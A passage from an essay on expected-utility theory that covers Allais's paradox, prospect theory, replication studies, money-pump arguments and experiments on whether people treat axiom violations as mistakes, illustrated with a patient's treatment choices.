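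Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of such choices has to be reckless, timid or intransitive. Under a reckless theory, a person should accept the last gamble. Under a timid theory, they should refuse one of the trades, however much it multiplies the prize. Under an intransitive theory, they should accept each trade but reject the series as a whole.

Expected utility with an upper limit is timid. Suppose no outcome can have a utility above 1, and the patient has some chance of a life with a utility of 0.995. Cutting that chance by 1% multiplies her expected utility by 0.99, while a longer life can raise the utility from 0.995 to at most 1. Since 0.99 × 1 is less than 0.995, she refuses the trade, even if the new life is a billion times as long. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested, in discussing the St Petersburg game, that sensible people treat very small probabilities as zero. This rule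 also stops the series of trades at some point, but a 1% cut that takes her chance below the threshold then removes all of its value.

Whether the axioms rule out unbounded utilities depends on the form of continuity. Suppose a series of gambles offers an even chance of a prize with a utility of 2, then a one-in-three chance of a prize with a utility of 3, then a one-in-four chance of 4, and so on. Each gamble has an expected utility of 1, so the patient prefers it to a sure thing with a utility of ½. Yet her chance of winning anything shrinks towards zero. A strong continuity axiom could require a preference that holds all along the series to hold at its limit too, and then she would have to rate having no chance of a prize at least as highly as the sure thing. Leonetti shows that an axiom of this strength goes with utility functions that are all bounded, while a weaker one allows unbounded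 utilities as long as each lottery has finitely many outcomes.

Critch quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying, "I love life without limit or upper bound". Yudkowsky would rather have an 80% chance of living forever, plus a one-in-a-million chance of an unimaginably long but finite life, than an 80.0001% chance of living *N* years, however large *N* is. Critch suggests that living forever belongs to a higher level on Hausner's list. If the utility of a finite life grows without limit, something like this is necessary, because some finite life would exceed any ordinary number we assigned to living forever. But the preference doesn't require unlimited utilities. If the utility of *N* years rises towards 1 without reaching it, and living forever has a utility of 2, then a longer life is always better, the first gamble has an expected utility above 1.6, and the second stays below 0.81.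 An ordinary VNM function can therefore match the choice Yudkowsky describes, though not his claim to value life without an upper bound.

Numbers as large as a million years of life usually get into a model because somebody extends a formula. An interviewer asks a patient about lives of five, ten and twenty years, finds that a straight line fits her answers, and extends the line to a million. A curve that levels off at a century would fit the same answers almost as well, but unlike the line, it would imply that she would refuse to give up twenty certain years for a small chance of a million. Nobody has asked her about lives of a million years, and she might well have no ranking to report if they did.

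## Checking independence against what people choose

Economists have run more than two hundred experiments on independence, the remaining axiom. Nearly all of them are based on two pairs of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, a year after Paul Samuelson changed his mind and defended the axiom in print.

### One prize at a time

The usual argument for independence is that a lottery pays only one of its prizes, so no prize can make another more useful the way butter improves bread. Samuelson was not persuaded at first. Between mid-April and early May 1950 he wrote three papers attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*. According to *Samuelson & Expected Utility* (2017), he considered expected utility a convenient approximation, like the assumption that the value of one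 good does not depend on which others a person has. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had tried to infer the shape of the utility of money from the fact that people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Samuelson replied that "there's as much to be learned about gambling from Dostoyevsky as from Pascal".

Samuelson exchanged letters with Savage, Friedman and Jacob Marschak from May to September. Savage finally convinced him with one sentence, writing in effect that if one action never has a worse consequence than another, and has a better one in some possible event, any sane person would prefer it. Suppose a woman prefers lottery *M* to lottery *L*. She chooses one of them, and a coin flip decides whether she gets it (heads) or a third lottery *N* (tails). Choosing *M* gives her something better on heads and the same thing on tails, so by Savage's principle she should choose it. Combined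 with reduction of compound lotteries, this gives the independence axiom. By 1952 Samuelson was a firm supporter of expected utility.

Savage's principle is very hard to reject if "consequence" means a final prize. But it gives us independence only if lotteries count as consequences too, and a person might accept the principle for prizes without accepting it for lotteries. The argument from exclusive prizes has a similar gap. It shows that a person can't use two of the prizes together, but she may still feel differently about a 1% chance of getting nothing when she would otherwise be certain of a fortune than when she will probably get nothing anyway.

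### Allais's choices

Allais's first pair of choices depends on that difference. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B, because they would rather be certain of 100 million than risk ending up with nothing. They also choose D over C, because a 10% chance and an 11% chance seem much the same while 500 million is far more than 100 million. No VNM utility function allows both choices. If a person prefers A to B, then

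*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.89*u*(100) + 0.01*u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89*u*(100) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(100) > 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0).

Adding 0.89*u*(0) to both sides turns the left side into the expected utility of C and the right side into that of D, so she must prefer C to D. This holds whatever the three utilities are, so neither a great fear of poverty nor a great love of money can explain choosing A and D.

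The table shows where independence comes in. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. The two choices differ only in whether the shared tickets pay 100 million or nothing, and independence says that this should not matter. (A modeller could write regret into the outcomes, so that drawing ticket 1 under B becomes "nothing, after refusing a certain fortune", but Mongin and Baccelli argue that this defence fails.)

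Allais's second pair, now called the common-ratio problem, is simpler. In the version that made it famous, a person chooses between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. She then chooses between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice divides both chances of winning by four. If *u*(0) = 0 and she prefers the certain 3,000, then

*u*(3,000) > 0.8*u*(4,000),

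and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25*u*(3,000) > 0.2*u*(4,000),

so she must take the 3,000 in the second choice too.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this version in *Prospect Theory* (1979), which also contains a variant of Allais's first pair. The money was imaginary. A typical Israeli family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Safer option | Riskier option | People asked | Chose the safer |
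|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% of 2,400, 1% of nothing | 72 | 82% |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | 72 | 17% |
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 80% |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 95 | 35% |

Kahneman and Tversky's figures for the first pair are slightly inconsistent. If 82% took the safer option first and 83% took the riskier one second, at least 65% must have done both, but they counted only 44 of the 72, or 61%. At least one of their numbers is slightly wrong, but either way most of these people violated independence.

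They also asked the last question in two stages. Before the game starts, players choose either 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, which they receive only if they get through the first stage. The game has a 75% chance of ending at that stage. The final probabilities are the same as in the last row of the table, but most people now took the 3,000. This agrees with their choice between the certain 3,000 and the 80% chance, as independence requires. But people treated the game differently from its one-stage equivalent, which violates reduction of compound lotteries.

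### Weighting chances by rank

People may make these choices because they do not give each probability its full weight. A drop from 100% to 99% feels larger than a drop from 11% to 10%. A weighting function *w* maps each probability to the weight a person gives it, with *w*(0) = 0 and *w*(1) = 1.

Applying such a function directly, by multiplying the utility of each prize by the weight of its probability, leads to foolish choices. Suppose *w*(0.5) is 0.457 and utility is the amount of money. An even chance of $100 or $101 is then worth 0.457 × 100 + 0.457 × 101, or about 92, so the person would prefer a certain $100 to a gamble that pays at least $100.

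The economist John Quiggin published a solution in 1982, now called rank-dependent utility. It applies *w* to the chance of getting a given prize *or anything better*. List the prizes from best to worst as *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The value of the lottery is

*w*(*p*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + [*w*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − *w*(*p*₁)]*u*(*x*₂) + … + [1 − *w*(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ₋₁)]*u*(*x*ₙ).

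The weights now always add up to one, and moving probability from a worse prize to a better one never lowers the value. If *w*(*p*) = *p*, the formula reduces to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman adopted ranking in their 1992 version of prospect theory, which also measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, and makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. Their weighting function is

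*w*(*p*) = *p*^σ / (*p*^σ + (1 − *p*)^σ)^(1/σ).

When σ is somewhat below 1, *w* overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. With σ = 0.7, *w*(0.10) = 0.168, *w*(0.11) = 0.178 and *w*(0.99) = 0.948.

In Allais's choice between A and B, ticket 1 raises the chance of winning something from 99% to 100%, and its weight is 1 − 0.948 = 0.052. In the choice between C and D, the same ticket raises the chance from 10% to 11%, and its weight is 0.178 − 0.168 = 0.010. The same 1% chance therefore counts about five times as much in the first choice as in the second. The table shows the result for someone whose utilities are 0 for nothing, 0.9 for 100 million and 1 for 500 million.

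| Option | Expected utility | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| B | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.160 |
| D | 0.100 | 0.168 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities chooses B and D, while the rank-dependent person chooses A and D, as Allais expected. Any utility for 100 million between about 0.77 and 0.94, not just 0.9, produces the same choices.

The same weights fit the common-ratio choices if the utility of 3,000 is between 68% and 87% of the utility of 4,000. For example, it is 79% if utility is money raised to the power 0.8. But with these weights, no single power curve fits both of Allais's problems, because his first pair requires a power below 0.17 and the common-ratio pair requires one above 0.47. Someone who shows both patterns must have a utility curve that flattens more at enormous sums than a power curve can.

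### Repeating the experiments

Kahneman and Tversky's results have replicated well. In 2019 an international team put 17 of their questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, again using imaginary money but adjusting the prizes to local incomes. Both of the 1979 pairs in the table produced a significant shift in the original direction in every country, although 77% of all the effects the study measured were smaller than in 1979. The team calculated that prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices and expected utility for about 44%. This comparison somewhat favours prospect theory, because with suitable weights prospect theory also allows every choice that expected utility does.

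Other questions give less regular results. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies on Allais's first pair and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". The table gives five of the experiments. "Allais's pattern" means choosing A and D, and "reverse pattern" means choosing B and C, which violates independence just as much.

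| Experiment | People | Consistent with independence | Allais's pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of imaginary dollars | 236 | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| The same prizes, with the lotteries split into stages | 212 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Millions in imaginary money, Dutch public | 401 | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Real prizes up to $28, Dutch public | 524 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Real prizes up to $34, with equal chances of the best prize and nothing in B | 70 | 51% | 4% | 44% |

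Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing each option as a single lottery, instead of in stages or as frequencies, makes Allais's pattern about 13 percentage points more common. Doubling a real prize adds about 3 points. (They describe this in their manuscript as the effect of a 1% increase, but their regression uses the logarithm of the prize.) The pattern also becomes more common as the middle prize approaches the top one, as with Kahneman and Tversky's prizes of 2,400 and 2,500. Imaginary money seems to add 10 points, though the estimate loses statistical significance once they allow for similarities between experiments from the same article.

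The last row of the table is a problem for prospect theory as well as for expected utility. In that experiment, B was a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing, C was a 50% chance of the middle prize, and D was a 25% chance of the top one. With the weights used above, prospect theory predicts that a person will choose B over A only if the middle prize has less than 44% of the utility of the top one, and C over D only if it has more than 64%. No one can meet both conditions, yet 44% of the participants chose both B and C. Replacing expected utility with the standard weighting function would have made the model fit their choices less well.

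### How much of it is noise

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and these errors can look like violations of independence. Suppose someone ranks lotteries by expected utility but makes a random error each time she compares two. In the first question, the certain 3,000 is better than the 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.1 on her scale. The second question divides both probabilities by four, which reduces the difference to 0.025. If her error is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2, she chooses the 3,000 option 75% of the time in the first question but only 56% of the time in the second. An experimenter who compared the two percentages without allowing for random error would conclude that she violates independence.

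To get around this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, asked 900 people to name sums of money instead of choosing between gambles. People gave the certain sum they considered as good as, say, an 80% chance of $40, and the sum that, received with a 25% chance, would be as good as a 20% chance of $40. Expected utility theory implies that the two sums are equal. If people valued certainty as Kahneman and Tversky thought, the second sum should be higher, but the study found no systematic difference of this kind.

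Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that this result depends on where the noise comes from. If the person's utilities for the prizes vary between occasions, the errors shrink along with the probabilities, and comparing the two percentages is fair. They also show that noise can distort average valuations. When utility flattens with wealth, an error that raises a valuation moves it by more dollars than an equal error that lowers it, so averages can differ between the two questions even for someone who satisfies independence. But if the errors are the same size in both questions, they affect the second more and raise its average. That would look like a common-ratio effect, so this distortion can't easily explain why McGranaghan and colleagues didn't find one.

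Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose looking at which option the majority chooses. The person with random errors chose the safer option less often in the second question, but still more than half the time, and errors of that kind could never make her choose it less than half the time. In 1979 the share choosing the safer option fell from 80% to 35%, so the majority switched to the riskier one. Across 143 experiments on common-ratio choices, the share choosing the safer option fell in 79%. The majority switched as it did in 1979 in 41% of the experiments, and in the opposite direction in 7%.

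This test can still give the wrong result for a mixed group. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer the safer option in both questions and the rest prefer the riskier one. If the first group choose reliably in the first question but at random in the second, the safer option's share falls from two-thirds to one-third, although nobody's underlying preferences violate independence. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore count results as compatible with expected utility if noise of this sort could produce them, provided that people choose the option they prefer at least half the time in each question. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that this standard hardly ever detects violations. In their simulations of people who follow prospect theory, the standard rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 trials, compared with 9,727 for the majority test.

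Even so, one of the two results from 1979 fails this very lenient standard. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's first pair, 82% took the certain 2,400. At least 64% must therefore have preferred the safer options, because the other 36% could add at most 18 points by choosing at random. At least half of that 64%, or 32% of the group, should then have taken the safer option in the second question, but only 17% did. Their common-ratio result passes, because the same reasoning requires at least 30% to take the safer option the second time, and 35% did. So noise might explain the common-ratio result, but it is a poor explanation of the Allais result.

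The most informative recent experiment asks about both problems together. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, collected valuations from 2,102 people for 20 combinations of probabilities. One set uses these lotteries:

- A pays $27 for certain.
- B pays $35 with a 90% chance.
- B′ pays $35 with a 9% chance and $27 with a 90% chance.
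- C pays $27 with a 10% chance.
- D pays $35 with a 9% chance.

A, B, C and D form a common-ratio problem. Replacing B with B′ gives a problem like Allais's first pair. B′ is a mixture of nine parts A to one part B, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer A to B′ as well.

With probabilities close to the classic ones, the average valuations showed both of Allais's effects. Across much of the rest of the range, the common-ratio effect was modest and the common-consequence effect was strongly reversed. People also tended to prefer mixtures such as B′ to either of the lotteries being mixed. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, predicts this combination. It was also the most common pattern among individuals, but it made up only 15% of the observations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against independence, and it also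 counts against applying one weighting function to everybody.

### Boxes without risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea questions whether probability weights have anything to do with risk. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid its contents. In the "mirror" version, the experimenter opened all the boxes and paid the average, which in this example is $22.50 for certain, so a participant who valued the mirror at any other amount made a mistake.

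People usually value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average of $2.50, and a 90% chance of $25 at less than its average of $22.50. This is the main evidence for a weighting function like the one above. Oprea found the same pattern, at roughly the same strength, for the mirrors. The people who misvalued the mirrors most also tended to value the lotteries furthest from their averages. Oprea concludes that the pattern arises largely because combining many numbers into one is difficult.

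Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, attribute the pattern to a confusing design. Three-quarters of the participants made errors on comprehension questions about the instructions, and they chose plainly worse options five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the remaining quarter, the median valuations of the mirrors no longer show the pattern. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replies that this group's average valuations still show the pattern and that the median is a poor summary of such answers.

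Both can be right about the numbers, since a minority with large errors can move an average without affecting the median. In that case, difficulty with the calculation explains the behaviour of some people and not of others. Oprea also says in a shorter reply that the experiment does not reject prospect theory as a description of behaviour. A modeller who only wants to predict choices can use the weights whatever causes them, but a weight that comes from bad arithmetic is not evidence of what a person values.

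### What the assumption costs

Wrongly assuming independence for the patient with chronic pain matters more the further the modeller goes beyond the question she answered. She is indifferent between the pain and an operation with an 85% chance of full health, so an expected-utility model gives the pain a utility of 0.85. If she actually weights probabilities by rank, with σ = 0.7, her true utility for the pain is *w*(0.85), which is 0.72.

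The error does no harm for treatments similar to that operation. The expected-utility model ranks the surgeon's 90% operation first, the experimental drug second and the pain third. The rank-dependent values, 0.78, 0.75 and 0.72, give the same order.

Suppose she becomes gravely ill. One treatment gives her a 20% chance of surviving, but with the pain, and another gives her a smaller chance of surviving in full health. According to the expected-utility model, the second treatment must offer at least a 0.2 × 0.85 = 17% chance to be as good as the first, but with her actual weights, 12% is enough. If the second treatment offered 14%, a doctor relying on the model would recommend the first, even though she would prefer the second.

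People make mistakes like this only when the choice is fairly close. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated how a person who follows prospect theory, with σ = 0.8 and utility equal to money to the power 0.8, would answer 3,645 common-ratio problems. Only 383 of them, about one in ten, produced a violation, and in all 383 the certain sum was within 20% of the gamble's expected value. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) measures the size of the violation in another way. For Kahneman and Tversky's version of Allais's first pair, changing the probabilities in the independence axiom by 0.02 is enough to reconcile the axiom with prospect theory.

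These results are less reassuring for someone who wants one set of utilities for many decisions. Each of the other 3,262 problems is compatible with some VNM utility function, but different problems may need different functions. Independence is convenient because a single indifference probability fixes an outcome's utility in every lottery that contains it. Without the axiom, the modeller must also ask more questions to find out how the patient weights probabilities, and the 2026 results suggest that even a good weighting function may fail for some lotteries.

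The axiom is easy to check at one point. After the patient answers 85% for the operation, the interviewer can ask what chance of full health is as good to her as a 20% chance of living with the pain, with death otherwise in both cases. An answer near 17% agrees with independence. An answer of 12% could be a violation or a slip, so the interviewer should ask both questions again on another day.

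## Deciding whether a violation is a mistake

Suppose the patient's answers to the two questions don't fit together. She is indifferent between living with the pain and an operation with an 85% chance of full health. She also says that a 12% chance of full health is as good as a 20% chance of living with the pain. The first answer implies a utility of 0.85 for living with the pain, and the second implies 0.6. She repeats both answers a week later. The modeller can accept both as part of what she values and give up independence, or treat one as a mistake and correct it, which requires deciding which answer is wrong.

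The theorem doesn't show whether the patient's violation is a mistake, because it establishes only what follows if her preferences satisfy the axioms. Counting violations doesn't show this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that faulty predictions don't settle how people should decide. To correct the patient, the modeller needs a reason to think she ought to satisfy the axioms, or evidence that she wants to.

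### From "if" to "every rational agent"

Popular accounts of the theorem often skip this step. The recent blog essay *Why Any Rational Agent Must Maximize Utility*, for example, states the four axioms, admits that continuity is probably the hardest to justify, and declines to defend any of them at length. It then assumes that every rational agent satisfies them and derives the utility function. By the end, it calls utility functions "a fundamental part of the universe" and applies them to companies, aliens and robots.

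The meaning of "rational" changes during the argument. At first, a rational person is by definition anyone who satisfies the four axioms, and the conclusion is simply the theorem. In the title, "rational" means something like "sensible". The conclusion then becomes that no sensible person makes Allais's choices or is torn between two careers, which von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove.

The essay gives brief reasons for some of the axioms. It justifies completeness on the grounds that an agent can't refuse to decide, but having to choose between two things is not the same as having a preference between them. Its argument for transitivity is better. Someone with cyclic preferences among fruits pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with the banana she started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, and it is the main argument for the axioms.

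### Paying to keep what you have

The patient from earlier prefers drugs to an implant, the implant to exercises, and exercises to drugs. She has a place on a course of drugs, and a clinic manager charges $20 for each change. She pays to switch to exercises, then to the implant, then back to drugs. She now has the place she started with and $60 less.

Refusing to pay anything is a weak reply, because if she prefers exercises to drugs, she should be willing to give up some small amount for them, and the manager can charge a cent. A better reply is that she can plan ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can see that switching to the implant will lead her back to drugs. She stops at exercises, having paid $20 for something she prefers to drugs, and nobody has exploited her.

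Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a version that works on people who plan ahead. The manager now makes three different offers. He first offers to leave her alone for $20. If she refuses, he offers her the implant instead of drugs, for free. If she refuses that too, he offers her exercises instead of drugs, also for free. To decide about the first offer, she works backwards from the last.

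| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: exercises for drugs | Exercises | Drugs | Accepts |
| Second: implant for drugs | Implant | Exercises, through the third offer | Accepts |
| First: pay $20, no more offers | Drugs, $20 poorer | Implant, through the second offer | Accepts |

She pays $20 to keep the drugs, though she could have kept them for nothing by refusing all three offers.

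The same trick works on someone who makes Allais's choices, preferring A to B and D to C. Suppose she owns D, which pays 500 million francs on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on the others. A dealer will look at the ticket and, if its number is 11 or lower, offer her a certain 100 million in exchange for her gamble, which by then is a 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Suppose she would accept. She can see in advance that accepting would turn D into C, which she likes less, so she pays when the dealer offers to stay away for 10,000 francs.

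If she would rather keep the gamble when the number is low, the dealer can exploit her other choice. She owns A, which pays 100 million on every ticket, and on a low number he will offer to swap that for the 10-in-11 chance of 500 million. Accepting would turn A into B, and she would accept, so again she pays him not to make the offer. Gustafsson also gives a longer version of the argument that makes no assumption about what she would do once she knew the number was low.

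### Sticking to a plan

The patient would keep both her drugs and her $20 if she decided at the start to refuse every offer and then did so. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, asks why she shouldn't consider the whole series of offers when choosing her moves.

Gustafsson replies that at the last offer she can have either drugs or exercises, and she prefers exercises, so keeping to her plan means choosing what she likes less. The earlier offers are gone, and Gustafsson holds that only the options still open to her should affect whether a choice is rational, a principle he calls decision-tree separability.

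She might change her preferences when she makes the plan, so that exercises no longer tempt her. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, since she had to give up the cycle to protect her money. She might instead care about keeping to her plans. The last offer is then a choice between "drugs, as planned" and "exercises, breaking the plan", and she can choose the drugs without going against any preference. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake, and acknowledges that this restriction departs from a purely formal theory of decision. If a modeller allowed every such description, the axioms would be empty, as Tversky warned. But a modeller who rules this one out is judging which concerns are reasonable, and people use money pumps because they hope to avoid such judgements.

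Some cycles also come from rules that look sensible. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) describes an experiment in which 62 students chose between imaginary spouses who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen of them chose in a cycle, all in the same direction, as they would if they always took the candidate who was better on two of the three counts. Bar-Hillel and Margalit then imagine someone comparing two options on twelve equally important counts, with no way of telling how large the differences are. The tempting rule, choosing the option that is better on eleven of the twelve, can also produce a cycle when there are twelve or more options. They regard exposure to money pumps as a nuisance that may be less trouble than removing the cycle. Gustafsson does not think the size of the nuisance matters. He considers a set of preferences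 irrational if there is any possible situation in which it would make a person pay for what she could keep for free, even if she never meets the manager.

People who satisfy all the axioms can also lose money or pass up a sure gain if the offers never end. Suppose a dealer gives someone more money at every step and lets her stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a fee. Each step looks worth taking, but Gustafsson replies that a person who plans ahead can't be required to take every step, because she would see that this is worse than taking none. Yet wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping one step later. So passing up a sure gain is not always a sign of irrationality, and Gustafsson's argument has to rely on the narrower claim that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free.

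### Exploiting someone who is torn

The patient who is torn between two views of her pain is harder to exploit. Living with the pain has a utility of 0.85 on one view and 0.95 on the other. She has a place for the surgeon's 90% operation, which she doesn't rank against living with the pain. Suppose she gives up the place, and another hospital then offers her an operation with an 89% survival rate. She doesn't rank that against the pain either, so she might accept. Neither step goes against her preferences, but she would have exchanged a 90% chance of full health for an 89% chance.

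But she doesn't have to accept the second place. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggests that people like her adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. She has given up the 90% place, so she refuses the 89% one and lives with the pain, which she doesn't consider any worse.

Thornley proves that this policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming and plans ahead. Suppose it did. Then she would have turned down a first option, and the policy would now forbid a second because it is worse than the first, leaving her only a third that is worse still. By transitivity, the third would also be worse than the first. She would have seen this coming and kept the first option.

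Gustafsson has a pump meant to force the torn patient's hand. Suppose she holds the 90% place and expects four offers, each of which ends the series if she accepts it:

1. a place for an 89% operation
2. a place for an 88% operation
3. living with the pain
4. living with the pain and paying $20

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps her place for the 90% operation. At the fourth offer she has no preference, provided that $20 is too little to give her one, so she might accept. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her in pain and $20 poorer, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the pain alone. Gustafsson concludes that she should accept the third offer. If she expects to do that, the second offer is a choice between an 88% operation and the pain. Again she has no preference, so she might accept. Refusing the first offer could then leave her with the 88% operation instead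 of an 89% one, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the 89% operation. So she accepts the first offer, and her chance of survival is one percentage point lower than if she had refused all four.

Thornley's policy blocks the last step. Once she has refused the pain alone, she will not accept the pain with a $20 charge, so she can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson would reply that, by decision-tree separability, the earlier refusal no longer matters at the fourth offer. This reply is less convincing here than it was for the cycle, because the patient with the cycle has to choose what she likes less to keep to her plan, while the torn patient only lets her past choices decide between two options she doesn't rank.

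### What the theorems say about exploitation

Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" cited in writing about AI safety and found none that shows that every agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow strategies that are worse by its own standards than others it could have followed. Thornley's main target is the common claim that the theorems do show this, from which people infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility.

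The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that a person whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but they place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem shows that a policy maximises expected utility, for some probabilities that are all above zero, exactly when no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Some readers replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, but a broader definition doesn't produce a theorem that violators must be exploitable.

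Gustafsson's book doesn't contain one either. A money-pump argument depends on assumptions that a person can reject, such as decision-tree separability, and Gustafsson lists them after each argument. He also argues for a different conclusion, that violating the axioms is irrational, whereas Thornley says that violators can avoid losing anything. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness fails. That is true of the arguments for the full axioms, but Gustafsson's money pumps against strict cycles and Allais's choices don't assume completeness.

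Gustafsson offers only what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. The patient who puts survival before everything else will pay some fixed fee, say $100, to remove any risk of death, however small. In return she gets a tiny increase in safety rather than nothing at all.

If the patient's answers form a strict cycle, the modeller has a fairly good reason to check them with her, because the patient can avoid the money pump only by choosing what she likes less or by caring about her plans. The money-pump argument gives much less reason to force a ranking on someone who is torn.

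### What people do on reflection

The modeller can also ask the patient whether she thinks she has made a mistake. Savage asked himself this after Allais gave him the choices in Paris in 1952. He had chosen A and D. He then wrote the gambles out by ticket number and saw that only the first eleven tickets mattered in each pair, and that they offered the same choice in both. He preferred the certain fortune in that choice, so he kept A and switched from D to C. In 1954 he wrote that by reversing his preference he had "corrected an error".

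Savage could have satisfied the axiom equally well by keeping D and switching from A to B. His table also makes it easy to overlook what Allais cared about, since someone who reads it one column at a time never sees that A is the only option without any risk. (*Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that their disagreement can also be understood as one about transitivity and reduction.)

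In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage when given explicit arguments for the axiom, and violations persisted. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse got the same result in two high-powered studies published in 2024 and 2025.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking about the axioms first. They showed 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, rules illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. Participants decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that either could determine their pay. The rules included transitivity, independence and four other axioms, along with the opposite of each. Under the opposite of independence, for example, someone who chooses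 one gamble over another should reverse that choice once both are mixed with a third.

About 85% of the answers accepted an axiom, and about 10% accepted the opposite of one. Participants then made 33 choices between gambles, selected to provoke violations. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between their choices and an axiom they had accepted. Participants could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave everything as it was. Nielsen and Rehbeck later repeated the test of the independence axiom with 500 people online.

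| Accepted rule | Violations | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

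Nielsen and Rehbeck count a changed choice as an admitted mistake, and by that measure people regard about half of their violations as mistakes. This is believable for transitivity but not for independence. Online participants changed their choices to fit independence 31% of the time, and changed them equally often to fit the opposite rule, which makes no sense. Some of those who switched to the opposite rule may have been tired, confused or eager to please the experimenters. Whatever the reason, the revisions in favour of independence could have the same cause. People who did better than average on a test of careful thinking were also no more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom.

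Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data so that people with many violations didn't count for more than others. They found that participants revised their choices to fit the axiom more often than to fit its opposite for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Under the second, which is different from the independence axiom, someone who picks a gamble from a set of three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. In a new experiment with 451 people, those who had accepted and violated this second axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, against 7% for its opposite.

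Bayle and colleagues give two explanations for the result on independence. People may reject the axiom, or it may be so complicated that they can't see how they have violated it. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but a modeller would respect the choice in the first case and explain the axiom again in the second. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that both ways of running these experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants could accept independence or its opposite, but none of the rules they were offered suited someone who cares about how spread out a gamble's possible results are. An interviewer who shows the patient Savage's argument should also show her the best opposing argument.

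### Caring about the spread

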